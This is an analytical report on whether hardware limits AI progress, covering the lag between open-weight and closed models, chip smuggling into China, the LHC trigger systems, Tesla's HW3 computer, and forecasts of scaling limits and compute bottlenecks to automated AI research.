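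The gap between the best open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, and the best closed ones is fairly small. Epoch AI estimated it at four months in May 2026, slightly more than in October 2025 (*The Epoch Brief*, 2026). Epoch AI also estimated that Chinese models have been seven months behind American ones on average since 2023. In tests of hacking skills in October 2026, the best open-weight model was six to seven months behind.

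These lags do not measure the effect of hardware, partly because some open-weight developers faced no chip restrictions. Many open-weight models are Chinese, but Meta and other American companies, which have full access to NVIDIA's best chips, have also released some. Restricted chips have also reached China through smuggling. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought in the equivalent of 290,000 to 1.6 million H100s through 2025. The median estimate of 660,000 would be about a third of China's AI computing power. Trade figures provide separate evidence of smuggling through Malaysia. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. Epoch AI considers this gap consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips.

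The first restrictions mainly limited the links between chips, and a year later the United States banned sales of the H800 to China. NVIDIA then sold China the H20, which had about a seventh of the H100's arithmetic rate but slightly more memory bandwidth. This made it much worse for training models but well suited to generating text. A single figure for the lag combines the effects of all these rules.

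Chinese and American developers differ in their methods as well as their chips. In the 2024 interview, Liang estimated that the best Chinese developers needed twice as much computing as the best foreign ones because of weaker model designs and training methods, and twice as much again because their models learned less from their data. Together, these differences would require four times as much computing, even on identical chips. But developers who are behind can copy published methods and train their models on the answers of stronger ones, which would make the lag smaller than expected from the difference in hardware alone.

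Chinese models lag by about seven months on average, and the length of the lag isn't enough to tell whether chips or methods caused it, because either could produce it. Epoch AI's best guess is that better methods cut the compute needed for a given result tenfold each year. At that rate, by a rough calculation, a developer with a quarter of the leader's chips would need about seven months to reach the leader's present level. So would a developer with the same chips whose methods needed four times as much compute.

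## Systems whose sensors deliver more than they can process

Sensor data keep arriving, so a machine that cannot process them in time has to discard some or analyse them less thoroughly. A language model's user, by contrast, can wait until later when chips are scarce.

### Choosing collisions at the Large Hadron Collider

The Large Hadron Collider (LHC), at the European physics laboratory CERN, sends bunches of protons in opposite directions around a 27-kilometre ring. Bunches can cross inside each detector every 25 nanoseconds, or 40 million times a second. Some bunch slots are empty, so the average is closer to 30 million, as the CMS Collaboration (2024) explains in *Enriching the physics program of the CMS experiment*. One crossing can produce dozens of collisions. In 2022 and 2023 there were about two billion collisions a second, according to the ATLAS Collaboration (2025) in *Configuration,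 Performance, and Commissioning of the ATLAS b-jet Triggers*.

ATLAS and CMS are the collider's two large general-purpose detectors. Physicists call the record of one crossing an event, and a full ATLAS event is about 1.5 megabytes. Saving 30 million events a second would require about 45 terabytes of storage every second. Both detectors therefore have a trigger, a two-stage filter that selects which events to keep.

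| Stage | ATLAS: events kept per second | ATLAS: time to decide | CMS: events kept per second | CMS: time to decide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First (custom electronics) | 100,000 | under 2.5 microseconds | about 100,000 | about 4 microseconds |
| Second (software) | about 3,000 | about 300 milliseconds | several thousand | up to about 600 milliseconds (2018) |

The first stage uses only coarse data on energy deposits and on muons, particles that pass through most of the detector. New data arrive every 25 nanoseconds, and *The ATLAS Experiment at the CERN Large Hadron Collider* (2023) gives a limit of 2.5 microseconds for processing each crossing, so the electronics handle about 100 crossings at once. The second stage uses about 60,000 processor cores to examine the full data, as Toffolin (2026) describes in *The ATLAS Trigger System*. That allows each event an average of 0.6 seconds on one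 core. ATLAS keeps about one crossing in 10,000 and stores 4.5 gigabytes a second in its main data stream.

Some of these limits are easier to relax than others. At CMS, the detector's wiring and electronics limit the first stage to about 100,000 events a second. Above that rate, the detector would miss new events while still sending out old ones. The second stage can handle more if CERN buys more processors, and adding storage is cheaper than adding processors.

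The trigger discards some collisions that physicists want to study. Low-energy collisions are far more common than high-energy ones, so the trigger rejects most of them, including any that might contain a light, undiscovered particle. By 2011, more intense beams had forced CMS to set such strict thresholds that it could no longer search for certain lighter particles that decay into two jets (sprays of particles).

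CMS recovered part of this ability without recording more data. For some events, it began saving only the results of the trigger's analysis, such as the energy and direction of each jet, in a record about a hundred times smaller. This method, called scouting, collected up to 30,000 events a second in 2022, about ten times the standard rate. The standard trigger for pairs of muons requires one muon with a momentum above 17 GeV (a unit of energy that physicists also use for momentum) and another above 8 GeV, while the scouting trigger requires only 3 GeV for each. CMS also stores some raw data on tape until processors are free. In 2018 it collected about 10 billion events with pairs of bottom quarks this way.

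The upgrade of a third detector, LHCb, comes close to testing whether the first stage was a binding limit. Its old hardware trigger passed on only about a million events a second. For the run that began in 2022, physicists replaced the readout electronics, removed the hardware trigger and used GPUs to analyse every crossing. *A Comparison of CPU and GPU implementations for the LHCb Experiment* (2021) predicted that this would double the efficiency of selecting decays into hadrons, which are particles made of quarks. *Measurements of charmed meson and antimeson production asymmetries* (2025) reports a significant improvement for these decays. Other parts of the detector changed too, but the prediction and the result both suggest that the old trigger had limited what LHCb could measure.

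Better algorithms also help. When ATLAS improved the software that recognises jets from bottom quarks, its trigger became 50% more efficient at selecting certain decays of pairs of Higgs bosons.

### Neural networks that look for unusual collisions

A trigger designed around known or predicted particles might reject something nobody has predicted, and CMS cannot recover a rejected event. So since 2024 CMS has run two neural networks, AXOL1TL and CICADA, in the first stage of its trigger to look for unusual events. They run on field-programmable gate arrays (FPGAs), chips whose circuits engineers can reconfigure after manufacture.

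AXOL1TL is based on an autoencoder, a network that learns to compress data into a few numbers and then reconstruct them. CMS trained it on events recorded without any selection, nearly all of them ordinary, so it reconstructs unusual events poorly. An early version had only 50 nanoseconds to score an event, according to *Machine Learning on Heterogeneous, Edge, and Quantum Hardware for Particle Physics (ML-HEQUPP)* (2026). To meet that limit, it ran only the compression half of the network and calculated a score from the compressed numbers. The fifth version, from 2025, scores events by the reconstruction error itself and catches more of most kinds of simulated new particle at the same rate, as Giacalone (2026) reports in *Machine learning for trigger, reconstruction and generation*. CICADA, a small network that CMS trained to imitate the scores of a larger one, works on the raw pattern of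 energy deposits.

*Model-independent searches and anomaly detection at the CMS experiment* (Vami, 2026) reports that the two networks selected more than four billion events in 2024. Events that no other trigger would have kept made up less than 1% of the first stage's output. Z bosons, which are relatively rare and energetic, stood out clearly among AXOL1TL's selections, although the network had not been trained to recognize them. CMS has not yet searched these events for new particles. ATLAS has a similar system, GELATO, but it still runs at one event a second in the first stage, compared with a target of 500.

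Nobody knows whether the triggers have discarded events that would have led to a discovery. The events that CMS records without selection show what typical rejected events look like, but something that happens once in ten billion crossings would almost never appear among them. Physicists certainly lose data on low-energy processes because of the hardware limit. But ATLAS and CMS discovered the Higgs boson in 2012 while discarding nearly all the data from their detectors.

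### Tesla's older driving computer

A car has to respond to the road immediately, using its onboard computer, while physicists can analyse a collider's stored events for years. Tesla's Hardware 3 (HW3) is the clearest case of a company blaming an onboard computer for a missing capability. Tesla installed it in about four million cars, starting in 2019, and began switching new cars to a newer computer, AI4 (also called HW4), in 2023. Tesla said the HW3 cars had all the hardware they needed to drive themselves.

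In April 2026 Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, said that HW3 could not support unsupervised driving, in which nobody has to watch the road. He attributed this to its memory bandwidth, which he said was an eighth of AI4's, according to Elektroniktidningen's *Halva Teslas flotta klarar inte självkörning*. The published specifications show a smaller gap. Tom's Hardware lists about 68 gigabytes per second for HW3 and about 224 for AI4, or about 3.3 times as much.

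At Tesla's annual meeting on 3 December 2026, Musk attributed the discrepancy to a defect in the HW3 chip, caused by a design licensed from another company. He said the defect reduced the chip's effective bandwidth from about a third of AI4's to an eighth. The news site Electrek estimated the effective bandwidth at 28 gigabytes per second, according to UA.News' *Гендиректор Tesla Ілон Маск визнав дефект чипа в близько 4 млн авто*. Musk did not name the supplier or say when Tesla found the problem.

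The camera images use little of this bandwidth. In 2021 Tesla described eight cameras that each took 36 images a second, with about 1.2 million pixels per image and 12 bits per pixel. Together they produced about 0.5 gigabytes per second, or 2% of even the lower estimate for HW3. The neural network that interprets the images needs much more, because the chip must read the network's learned values from memory.

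Suppose the car makes 30 decisions a second and reads each learned value once per decision, at one byte per value. At 224 gigabytes per second, AI4 could use a network of up to 7.5 billion values. At 28 gigabytes per second, HW3 could use only about 930 million. HW3 would need 0.27 seconds per decision to run the larger network, and a car at 108 kilometres an hour travels eight metres in that time. Tesla does not publish the size of its networks, so these figures only illustrate how low bandwidth forces a choice between a smaller network and slower reactions.

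Musk's explanation is therefore plausible, but Tesla has not published a test that isolates bandwidth. AI4 also has twice the memory and, by Tom's Hardware's estimate, at least three times the arithmetic rate. An upgrade would require new cameras too, and by Ashby's law a computer cannot respond to differences its cameras do not detect. Musk has an interest in which explanation people accept, because Tesla faces lawsuits over its promises and sells newer cars.

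Owners of HW3 cars still have no clear route to an upgrade. Musk suggested small factories to replace the computers and cameras in April, then moving directly to a later computer in July (UA.News, *Tesla did not answer shareholders about possible free HW3 upgrade*). On its October earnings call, Tesla skipped a shareholder question about free upgrades that ranked fifth by the number of shares behind it (Lambert, 2026, *Tesla skipped the most important shareholder question on its earnings call*). In December Musk confirmed that owners could transfer their self-driving software to a new AI4 car bought at a discount, but he gave no terms. HW3 cars run a reduced version of the software, v14 Lite, and Musk has not promised them version 15 (*Tesla отказывается от апгрейда HW3 ради перехода на AI4*).

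It is also unclear whether AI4 is enough. Musk said in November that AI4 could achieve "superhuman driving" (Teslarati, *Tesla eyes AI5 chip as exclusive Optimus trait, not needed for self-driving*). Tesla expects the first privately owned cars to join its robotaxi service around the second quarter of 2027, but it made similar promises about HW3. If AI4 succeeds, HW3 will have been a binding limit on four million cars but not on self-driving in general, because Tesla has sold a better computer since 2023.

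### An agent that watches a screen

Software that watches a computer screen has a milder version of the same problem. The agent in Epoch AI's screen-recording example takes in two images a second at 250 tokens each, so it fills a million-token window in about 33 minutes. An eight-hour working day would produce 14.4 million tokens. Epoch AI notes that screens with a lot of text might need more tokens per image, which would fill the window sooner.

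A longer record could fit in memory. DeepSeek V4.1-Flash's cache uses 890 bytes per token, and at that rate the whole day would need about 13 gigabytes. Most of the images would be nearly identical, since a screen changes little while someone reads. At one image every ten seconds, a million tokens would last 11 hours, although the agent might miss a menu that was open for two seconds.

A written summary would be shorter still, but Epoch AI acknowledges that it could omit tacit knowledge, such as how an experienced worker goes about a task. Epoch AI suggests that a model could use idle time to process its recent experience into a more useful record. A larger context window would not be enough by itself. In a test where models ran a simulated vending-machine business, some lost large sums long before their windows were full.

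### How much people take in and how much they use

People also discard most of what their senses deliver. In *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (2025), the neuroscientists Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister compared human performance at many tasks and found that it usually corresponds to about 10 bits per second. They estimated that the senses take in around a billion bits per second, a hundred million times as much.

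*More Electrodes, Faster Minds* (2026) explains that the lower figure measures how much uncertainty about a task's outcome a person removes each second. A fast typist writes 120 words a minute, or about ten characters a second. English text is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit, which gives 10 bits per second. Hitting a key harder or blinking between keystrokes does not change the text, so neither counts toward the figure.

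The neuroscientists Britton Sauerbrei and Andrew Pruszynski argue that the brain works at far more than 10 bits per second, because it also has to constantly process signals to control posture and movement. A typist's brain keeps her upright and controls her fingers, but the estimate includes only the letters she types.

The ratio of a hundred million also compares two different kinds of quantity. The figure for behaviour excludes everything predictable, whereas the figure for the senses is close to a raw data rate. Neighbouring points in an image usually look alike, so the image contains much less useful information than the raw rate suggests. Even after a large correction, people would still be acting on a tiny fraction of what they see and hear. At 10 bits per second, 80 years of 16-hour days come to about 2 gigabytes. If capability depended mainly on how fast information passes through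 a system, people would be able to do far less than they can.

Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, used sensory data in 2024 to argue for a different conclusion. He estimated that a four-year-old has been awake for 16,000 hours, and that the two million fibres of the optic nerves each carry about 10 bytes per second. This gives

16,000 × 3,600 × 2,000,000 × 10 ≈ 1.15 × 10^15 bytes.

Yann LeCun estimated that a large language model trained on 10^13 tokens, at 2 bytes each, received 2 × 10^13 bytes of data, about a fiftieth of what a four-year-old child has received through vision. He concluded that machines will not reach human-level intelligence by learning from text alone and need richer data such as video.

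The comparison depends heavily on the estimated data rate of each fibre. LeCun later used 1 byte per second, which reduces the child's total to about 1.15 × 10^14 bytes, roughly equal to his updated figure for language models. At 3 bytes per token, DeepSeek's 45 trillion training tokens come to 1.35 × 10^14 bytes, slightly more than the child's total. This doesn't mean that DeepSeek's model outperforms a four-year-old at everything the child can do.

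Much of what the child sees is also repetition, such as the same kitchen every morning. LeCun replies that a learner needs redundancy, because it can learn to predict one part of its input from another only if the parts are related. This is a good reason not to dismiss video as training data. But it also means that the number of bytes is a poor measure of how much there is to learn. Finzi and colleagues, for example, found that small images hold more information than text but much less structure.

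Raw input volume is therefore a poor guide to capability, and the content of the data matters more. A model trained on text can do algebra but has never practised pouring a drink, which a four-year-old can do without knowing any algebra. Children who are blind from birth learn to speak and reason without any of the visual data in LeCun's calculation.

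## Projections of when hardware would halt progress

In December 2025, the AI researcher Tim Dettmers forecast when hardware limits would stop AI from scaling. He wrote in *Why AGI Will Not Happen* that there were "maybe one, maybe two more years of scaling left", which puts the end between December 2026 and December 2027. Dettmers developed QLoRA, a popular method for adapting large models on modest hardware, so he knows the machines well. His argument has five steps:

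1. A computer has to bring data together before it can calculate with them. Smaller transistors make calculation cheaper but do much less for moving data. Large caches (stores of recently used data) are slower than small ones because they lie farther from the arithmetic units.
2. Adding arithmetic units therefore soon stops helping. Chipmakers could easily build a chip that performs 10^19 FLOP per second, but its memory could not supply the data.
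3. GPUs' performance per dollar peaked around 2018. Later gains came from features that help only once: 16-bit numbers, circuits for multiplying matrices, high-bandwidth memory, hardware for moving blocks of data, 8-bit numbers and 4-bit numbers.
4. Better connections within racks and data centres can still help, but those gains will run out in 2026 or 2027.
5. Steady progress in AI takes exponentially more computing. Improving GPUs used to cover most of this growth, but now spending has to grow exponentially instead, which will soon become infeasible.

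Dettmers does not rule out better models. He thinks a small company with better software might build the best one, which would make the largest data centres a poor investment.

He is right that moving data takes a lot of time and energy, but some of his details are doubtful. He says arithmetic takes up a trivial part of a modern chip, but it took up 39% of Google's second TPU. NVIDIA's P100 had 16-bit arithmetic and high-bandwidth memory in 2016, and its V100 had matrix circuits in 2017, so half of the features on his list came before the supposed peak. GPUs also kept improving at a fixed precision. The H100 performs about three times as many 16-bit FLOP per second as its predecessor, the A100, although it costs more.

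The last step of the argument is the weakest. Costs that grow exponentially must eventually become unaffordable, but Dettmers does not calculate how much developers could pay or how large a training run that would buy.

### How much of a chip's speed goes unused

Dan Fu, who leads work on GPU software at the cloud company Together AI, replied within a week. Together AI's *Research POV* (2025) summarises his case. Hardware utilisation is often only about 20% in leading training runs, such as those for DeepSeek V3 and Llama 4, and often below 10% when finished models run. Fu also notes that the models of 2025 were trained on older hardware, so they did not yet show the effect of the newest clusters. Together AI sells computing services, so it benefits if customers expect further progress.

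The developers' figures support the 20%, but also show that it depends on arithmetic precision. DeepSeek's technical report on V3 gives 37 billion active parameters, 14.8 trillion tokens and 2.66 million GPU-hours of pretraining. Each chip therefore performed about 3.4 × 10^14 FLOP per second by the 6 × N × D rule. Epoch AI lists 4 × 10^25 FLOP on 16,000 H100s over 72 days for Llama 3.1 405B, or 4.0 × 10^14 FLOP per second per chip. Meta announced 3.9 × 10^14 for its largest Llama 4 model. The table assumes Meta used H100s for both models.

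| Model | Main precision | FLOP per second per chip | Utilisation at that precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 16-bit | 4.0 × 10^14 | 40% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 8-bit | 3.4 × 10^14 | 17% |
| Llama 4 Behemoth | 8-bit | 3.9 × 10^14 | 20% |

The chips worked at similar speeds in all three runs. Utilisation halved because an H100's peak rate is twice as high with 8-bit numbers. This partly supports Dettmers, since doubling the peak rate did little to increase the actual speed. But the models differ in design, and the mixture-of-experts designs of DeepSeek and Llama 4 need more communication between chips.

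Low utilisation does not prove that a chip has capacity to spare, because its arithmetic units may be waiting for memory. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph (2024), in *Data movement limits to frontier model training*, calculate that an H100 has to perform about 299 multiplications of 8-bit numbers for each byte it reads to stay busy. When the chip generates text for a single user, with a model whose values each take one byte, it performs about one multiplication per byte, so utilisation is about 0.3% even if the memory is running at full speed.

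Software can still help if it does more arithmetic with each byte. For example, serving 100 users together could raise utilisation to about 33% if their caches are small. Fu's proposals to train in 4-bit precision and design software and hardware together could have a similar effect. Low utilisation therefore shows there may be room for improvement, but not how much of it engineers can use.

The possible gain from higher utilisation is also limited. Going from 20% to 100% would multiply useful computing by five, which equals about 13 months of growth at the 4.2-fold annual rate that Erdil and Schneider-Joseph give for training compute. Fu's argument is a good reply to the claim that progress must stop at once, but higher utilisation alone could not sustain progress for long.

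### How the forecasts have done so far

Dettmers's forecast remains open until December 2027, but later results count against his suggestion that Google's Gemini might signal a plateau. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, rose from 153.8 for GPT-5.2 in December 2025 to 167 for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. By the estimates in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, a developer using the same algorithms would need about 7.6 times as much training compute to gain 13 points. The index does not show how much of the gain came from hardware.

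The record for the computing capacity of a single data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026, and its spending was growing fourfold a year. This spending fits Dettmers's claim that costs now rise exponentially, but also shows that developers were still willing to pay.

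Some evidence is more favourable to him. Grok 4's training run was still the largest known a year after the model's release. However, developers may have kept larger runs secret, or spent their extra computing power on experiments and on running models.

Dettmers also called the transformer "close to physically optimal". DeepSeek V4 later needed far less memory for long inputs than its predecessor. *The End of GPU Scaling?*, a podcast in which he and Fu discussed their disagreement, listed designs beyond the classic transformer among the things to watch in 2026.

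In an online comment written no later than 2021, Dettmers had already predicted that computers would reach all the relevant physical boundaries "within a couple of years", far short of human processing capability. He thought a further hundredfold gain was realistic and anything more was wishful thinking. In 2015 he had estimated that matching a human brain would take at least 10^21 FLOP per second. NVIDIA's design for a Rubin data centre now exceeds that, though only with 4-bit numbers.

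This does not mean that the data centre matches a brain. Dettmers multiplied the number of synapses by the number of branches on each nerve cell, as if every synapse interacted with every branch, so his estimate may be far too high. But computers did not fall far short on his own measure, so his 2025 forecast deserves some extra doubt, although its argument about costs is partly new.

### How large a training run could be by 2030

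Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?* (2024) calculates how large a training run each resource would allow and concludes that a run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP would probably be feasible by 2030. That is 5,000 times the compute used to train Llama 3.1 405B and 400 times the compute used to train Grok 4.

The power estimate starts with Llama's 16,000 H100s, which needed 27 megawatts including cooling and other equipment. For a run 5,000 times as large, Epoch AI expected chips to become four times as efficient, 8-bit arithmetic to double the efficiency again, and the run to last three times as long. Together these would reduce the power required from 5,000 times Llama's by a factor of 24, to about 6 gigawatts.

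To estimate the supply, Epoch AI projected that US data centres would have about 90 gigawatts of capacity by 2030 and that uses other than AI would take 60. If one company had a third of the remaining 30 gigawatts and put 80% of its share into one run, it would have about 8 gigawatts spread over many sites. With similar calculations for chips, data and delays, Epoch AI arrived at these limits:

| Resource | Supply assumed for 2030 | Largest training run (FLOP) |
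|---|---|---|
| Power at one site | 1–5 gigawatts | 10^28 to 3 × 10^29 |
| Power across US sites | 2–45 gigawatts | 2 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^30 |
| Chips | equivalent of 20–400 million H100s | 10^29 to 5 × 10^30 |
| Data | 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens | 6 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^32 |
| Delays between steps | – | 3 × 10^30 to 10^32 |

Power would probably run short first, followed by chips. Neither limit is permanent. A company willing to pay for new power stations could get more electricity within three to five years. The figures describe what is feasible, but developers may not choose to attempt a run of this size, which would require investing hundreds of billions of dollars.

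Later forecasts changed the power estimate only moderately. PYMNTS's *AI Supercomputers May Run Into Power Constraints by 2030* quotes an Epoch AI projection from April 2025 that the leading AI supercomputer of June 2030 would need 9 gigawatts, 2 million chips and $200 billion. In a later white paper with the electricity research institute EPRI, Epoch AI estimated that the largest runs would need 4 to 16 gigawatts. At the time, Epoch AI estimated the capacity of all US AI data centres at about 5 gigawatts, so a single run might need more power than all of them had.

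Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* expects growth to continue until 2030. It names a loss of investor confidence, tight regulation, and shortages of chips or energy as the most credible reasons for a slowdown. If progress did slow in 2027 because investors withdrew or governments intervened, the slowdown would match the timing of Dettmers's forecast but would not confirm his argument.

### Why very large training runs become inefficient

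A training run could be inefficient even with enough chips and power. Developers can divide the work on each batch of tokens among many GPUs, but the model still has to process the batches one at a time, and each batch one layer at a time.

Dividing the work also means moving more data. Suppose a GPU multiplies two square matrices with n rows and n columns, at one byte per number. It performs n³ multiplications and moves 3n² bytes, or n/3 multiplications per byte. To keep an H100 busy, n must be about 900. If a developer spreads the same work over eight times as many GPUs, n halves for each GPU, and so does the number of multiplications per byte. The GPUs also have to send one another their partial results.

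Larger batches give each GPU more to do, but the useful batch size is limited. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph assume that the largest useful batch grows with the sixth root of training compute. With 1,000 times the compute, a model trained according to Hoffmann's rule would need about 32 times as many tokens, but the batch could be only 3.2 times as large. The model would have to process ten times as many batches in the same three months.

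Their calculations give three thresholds for a three-month run:

- Above about 10^28 FLOP, moving data starts to reduce utilisation on clusters with ordinary connections. Adding GPUs still speeds up training, but eight times as many might make it only four times as fast.
- With the fastest connections available in 2024, utilisation holds up until about 10^30 FLOP.
- At about 10^31 FLOP, fixed delays make a larger run impossible, however many GPUs a developer adds.

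On an A100, even the smallest matrix multiplication takes about 4.5 microseconds, and combining results across eight linked GPUs takes around 10. These delays hardly matter today because a typical multiplication in training takes 1 to 10 milliseconds, but a much larger run would have to complete each step much faster.

Erdil and Schneider-Joseph estimate that better connections could raise these limits by at most a factor of 100. To go further, developers would need larger useful batches or models with fewer, wider layers. One set of experiments suggests that the best batch size grows with the cube root of compute, which would allow much larger runs. However, Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's model leaves out some costs of real training, so the actual limits could be lower.

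In 2024 Erdil and Schneider-Joseph expected developers to reach training runs of 10^28 FLOP in about three years. That date is close to the end of Dettmers's forecast, and the two forecasts rest partly on the same cause, but Erdil and Schneider-Joseph predict lower efficiency at that point rather than an end to scaling. Grok 4 used a twentieth of that compute, and no training run known by mid-2026 had reached the limit.

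### Whether scarce computing would hold back automated research

Even if hardware stopped improving, AI systems might speed up progress by finding better algorithms. Whether they could do this with a fixed stock of chips depends on how well extra thinking can replace experiments. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ. If compute C and cognitive labour L have equal weight, a common formula for research output is

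R = (½C^ρ + ½L^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ.

Suppose C and L both start at 1, and AI raises L to 100 without changing C. With σ = 2, output rises about 30-fold. With σ = 0.5, output almost doubles, and even unlimited labour could at most double it. As σ approaches zero, the increase in output also approaches zero, because every project needs its fixed share of computing.

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to estimate σ for AI companies from changes in the relative prices of labour and compute. Their main model suggests that the two are strong substitutes. Their alternative model gives a σ of about zero, because it assumes that the compute needed for a useful experiment grows with the largest training runs. For example, if a useful experiment always takes 1% of the compute used to train a leading model, a tenfold increase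 in training compute means that each experiment needs ten times as much compute.

The data do not show which model is right, so *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) calls the evidence mixed. It also cites a study by Tom Davidson and colleagues, who find that fast enough automation of both software and hardware research could in principle cause an intelligence explosion even if some tasks remain hard to automate. That finding does not settle whether automating software research alone could cause one on a fixed stock of chips.

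*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, by Tom Cunningham and colleagues, including Whitfill and Wu, calls the earlier estimates of σ inconclusive. It instead calculates how much each point on Epoch AI's index must raise research productivity for progress to keep accelerating without more computing or staff. A 1% gain in algorithmic efficiency adds about 0.065 points to the index. If each point makes research 15% more productive, the gain produces about 1% more research effort, which they estimate yields another 1% gain in efficiency. Below 15%, each round adds less than the one before.

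They roughly estimate that the actual figure has been 9% since coding agents arrived, so they conclude that AI progress is not yet accelerating by itself. But they assume that algorithmic efficiency and research effort both triple each year. If efficiency grew tenfold a year, which is Epoch AI's best guess, the threshold under the same formula would fall to about 7%, and 9% would be enough for progress to accelerate by itself. Research effort may also be growing faster than they assume, which would raise the threshold again. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used for internal coding by AI had grown 100-fold in six months.

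Developers need compute both to run AI researchers and to test their ideas. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models only the compute that runs the researchers, so it doesn't address whether a shortage of experiments would stop them. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used about 90% of its 2024 R&D compute for experiments and 10% for the final training of its models.

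Cunningham and colleagues suggest that companies could measure the trade-off between labour and computing by giving research teams random amounts of each. A simpler option is to ask managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers or twice the chips. Until companies publish such data, a compute bottleneck is plausible but unproven. Such a bottleneck would limit only how much automated researchers could speed up progress. Even with σ near zero, research could keep growing as developers added chips.

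### What a slowdown in computing would do

Training compute cannot keep growing at its recent pace if spending stops rising. The forum post *Slowdown After 2028* projects that training compute will grow three to four times more slowly after 2027–2029. Repeating the scaling of the roughly six years after ChatGPT's release would then take another 20 to 25 years. The post describes this slowdown as a risk if training models to reason does not produce new general abilities and AI has not reached some crucial threshold by around 2030.

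The delay depends on how much the growth of training compute slows and how fast algorithms improve. Suppose that training compute now grows 3.55-fold a year, but would grow only 1.4-fold a year if all further growth came from better performance per dollar. If algorithmic efficiency still tripled each year, the combined gain would fall from about 10.7-fold to 4.2-fold a year, and progress that now takes six years would take about ten.

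The delay would be much longer if better algorithms also depend on more compute, as the experiments by Gundlach and colleagues suggest. If algorithmic progress slowed in the same proportion as compute growth, six years of progress would take about 23 years, close to the forum post's estimate. Dettmers would expect an even longer delay, because he thinks performance per dollar has already stopped improving. Growing revenue from AI could postpone the slowdown by paying for more chips.
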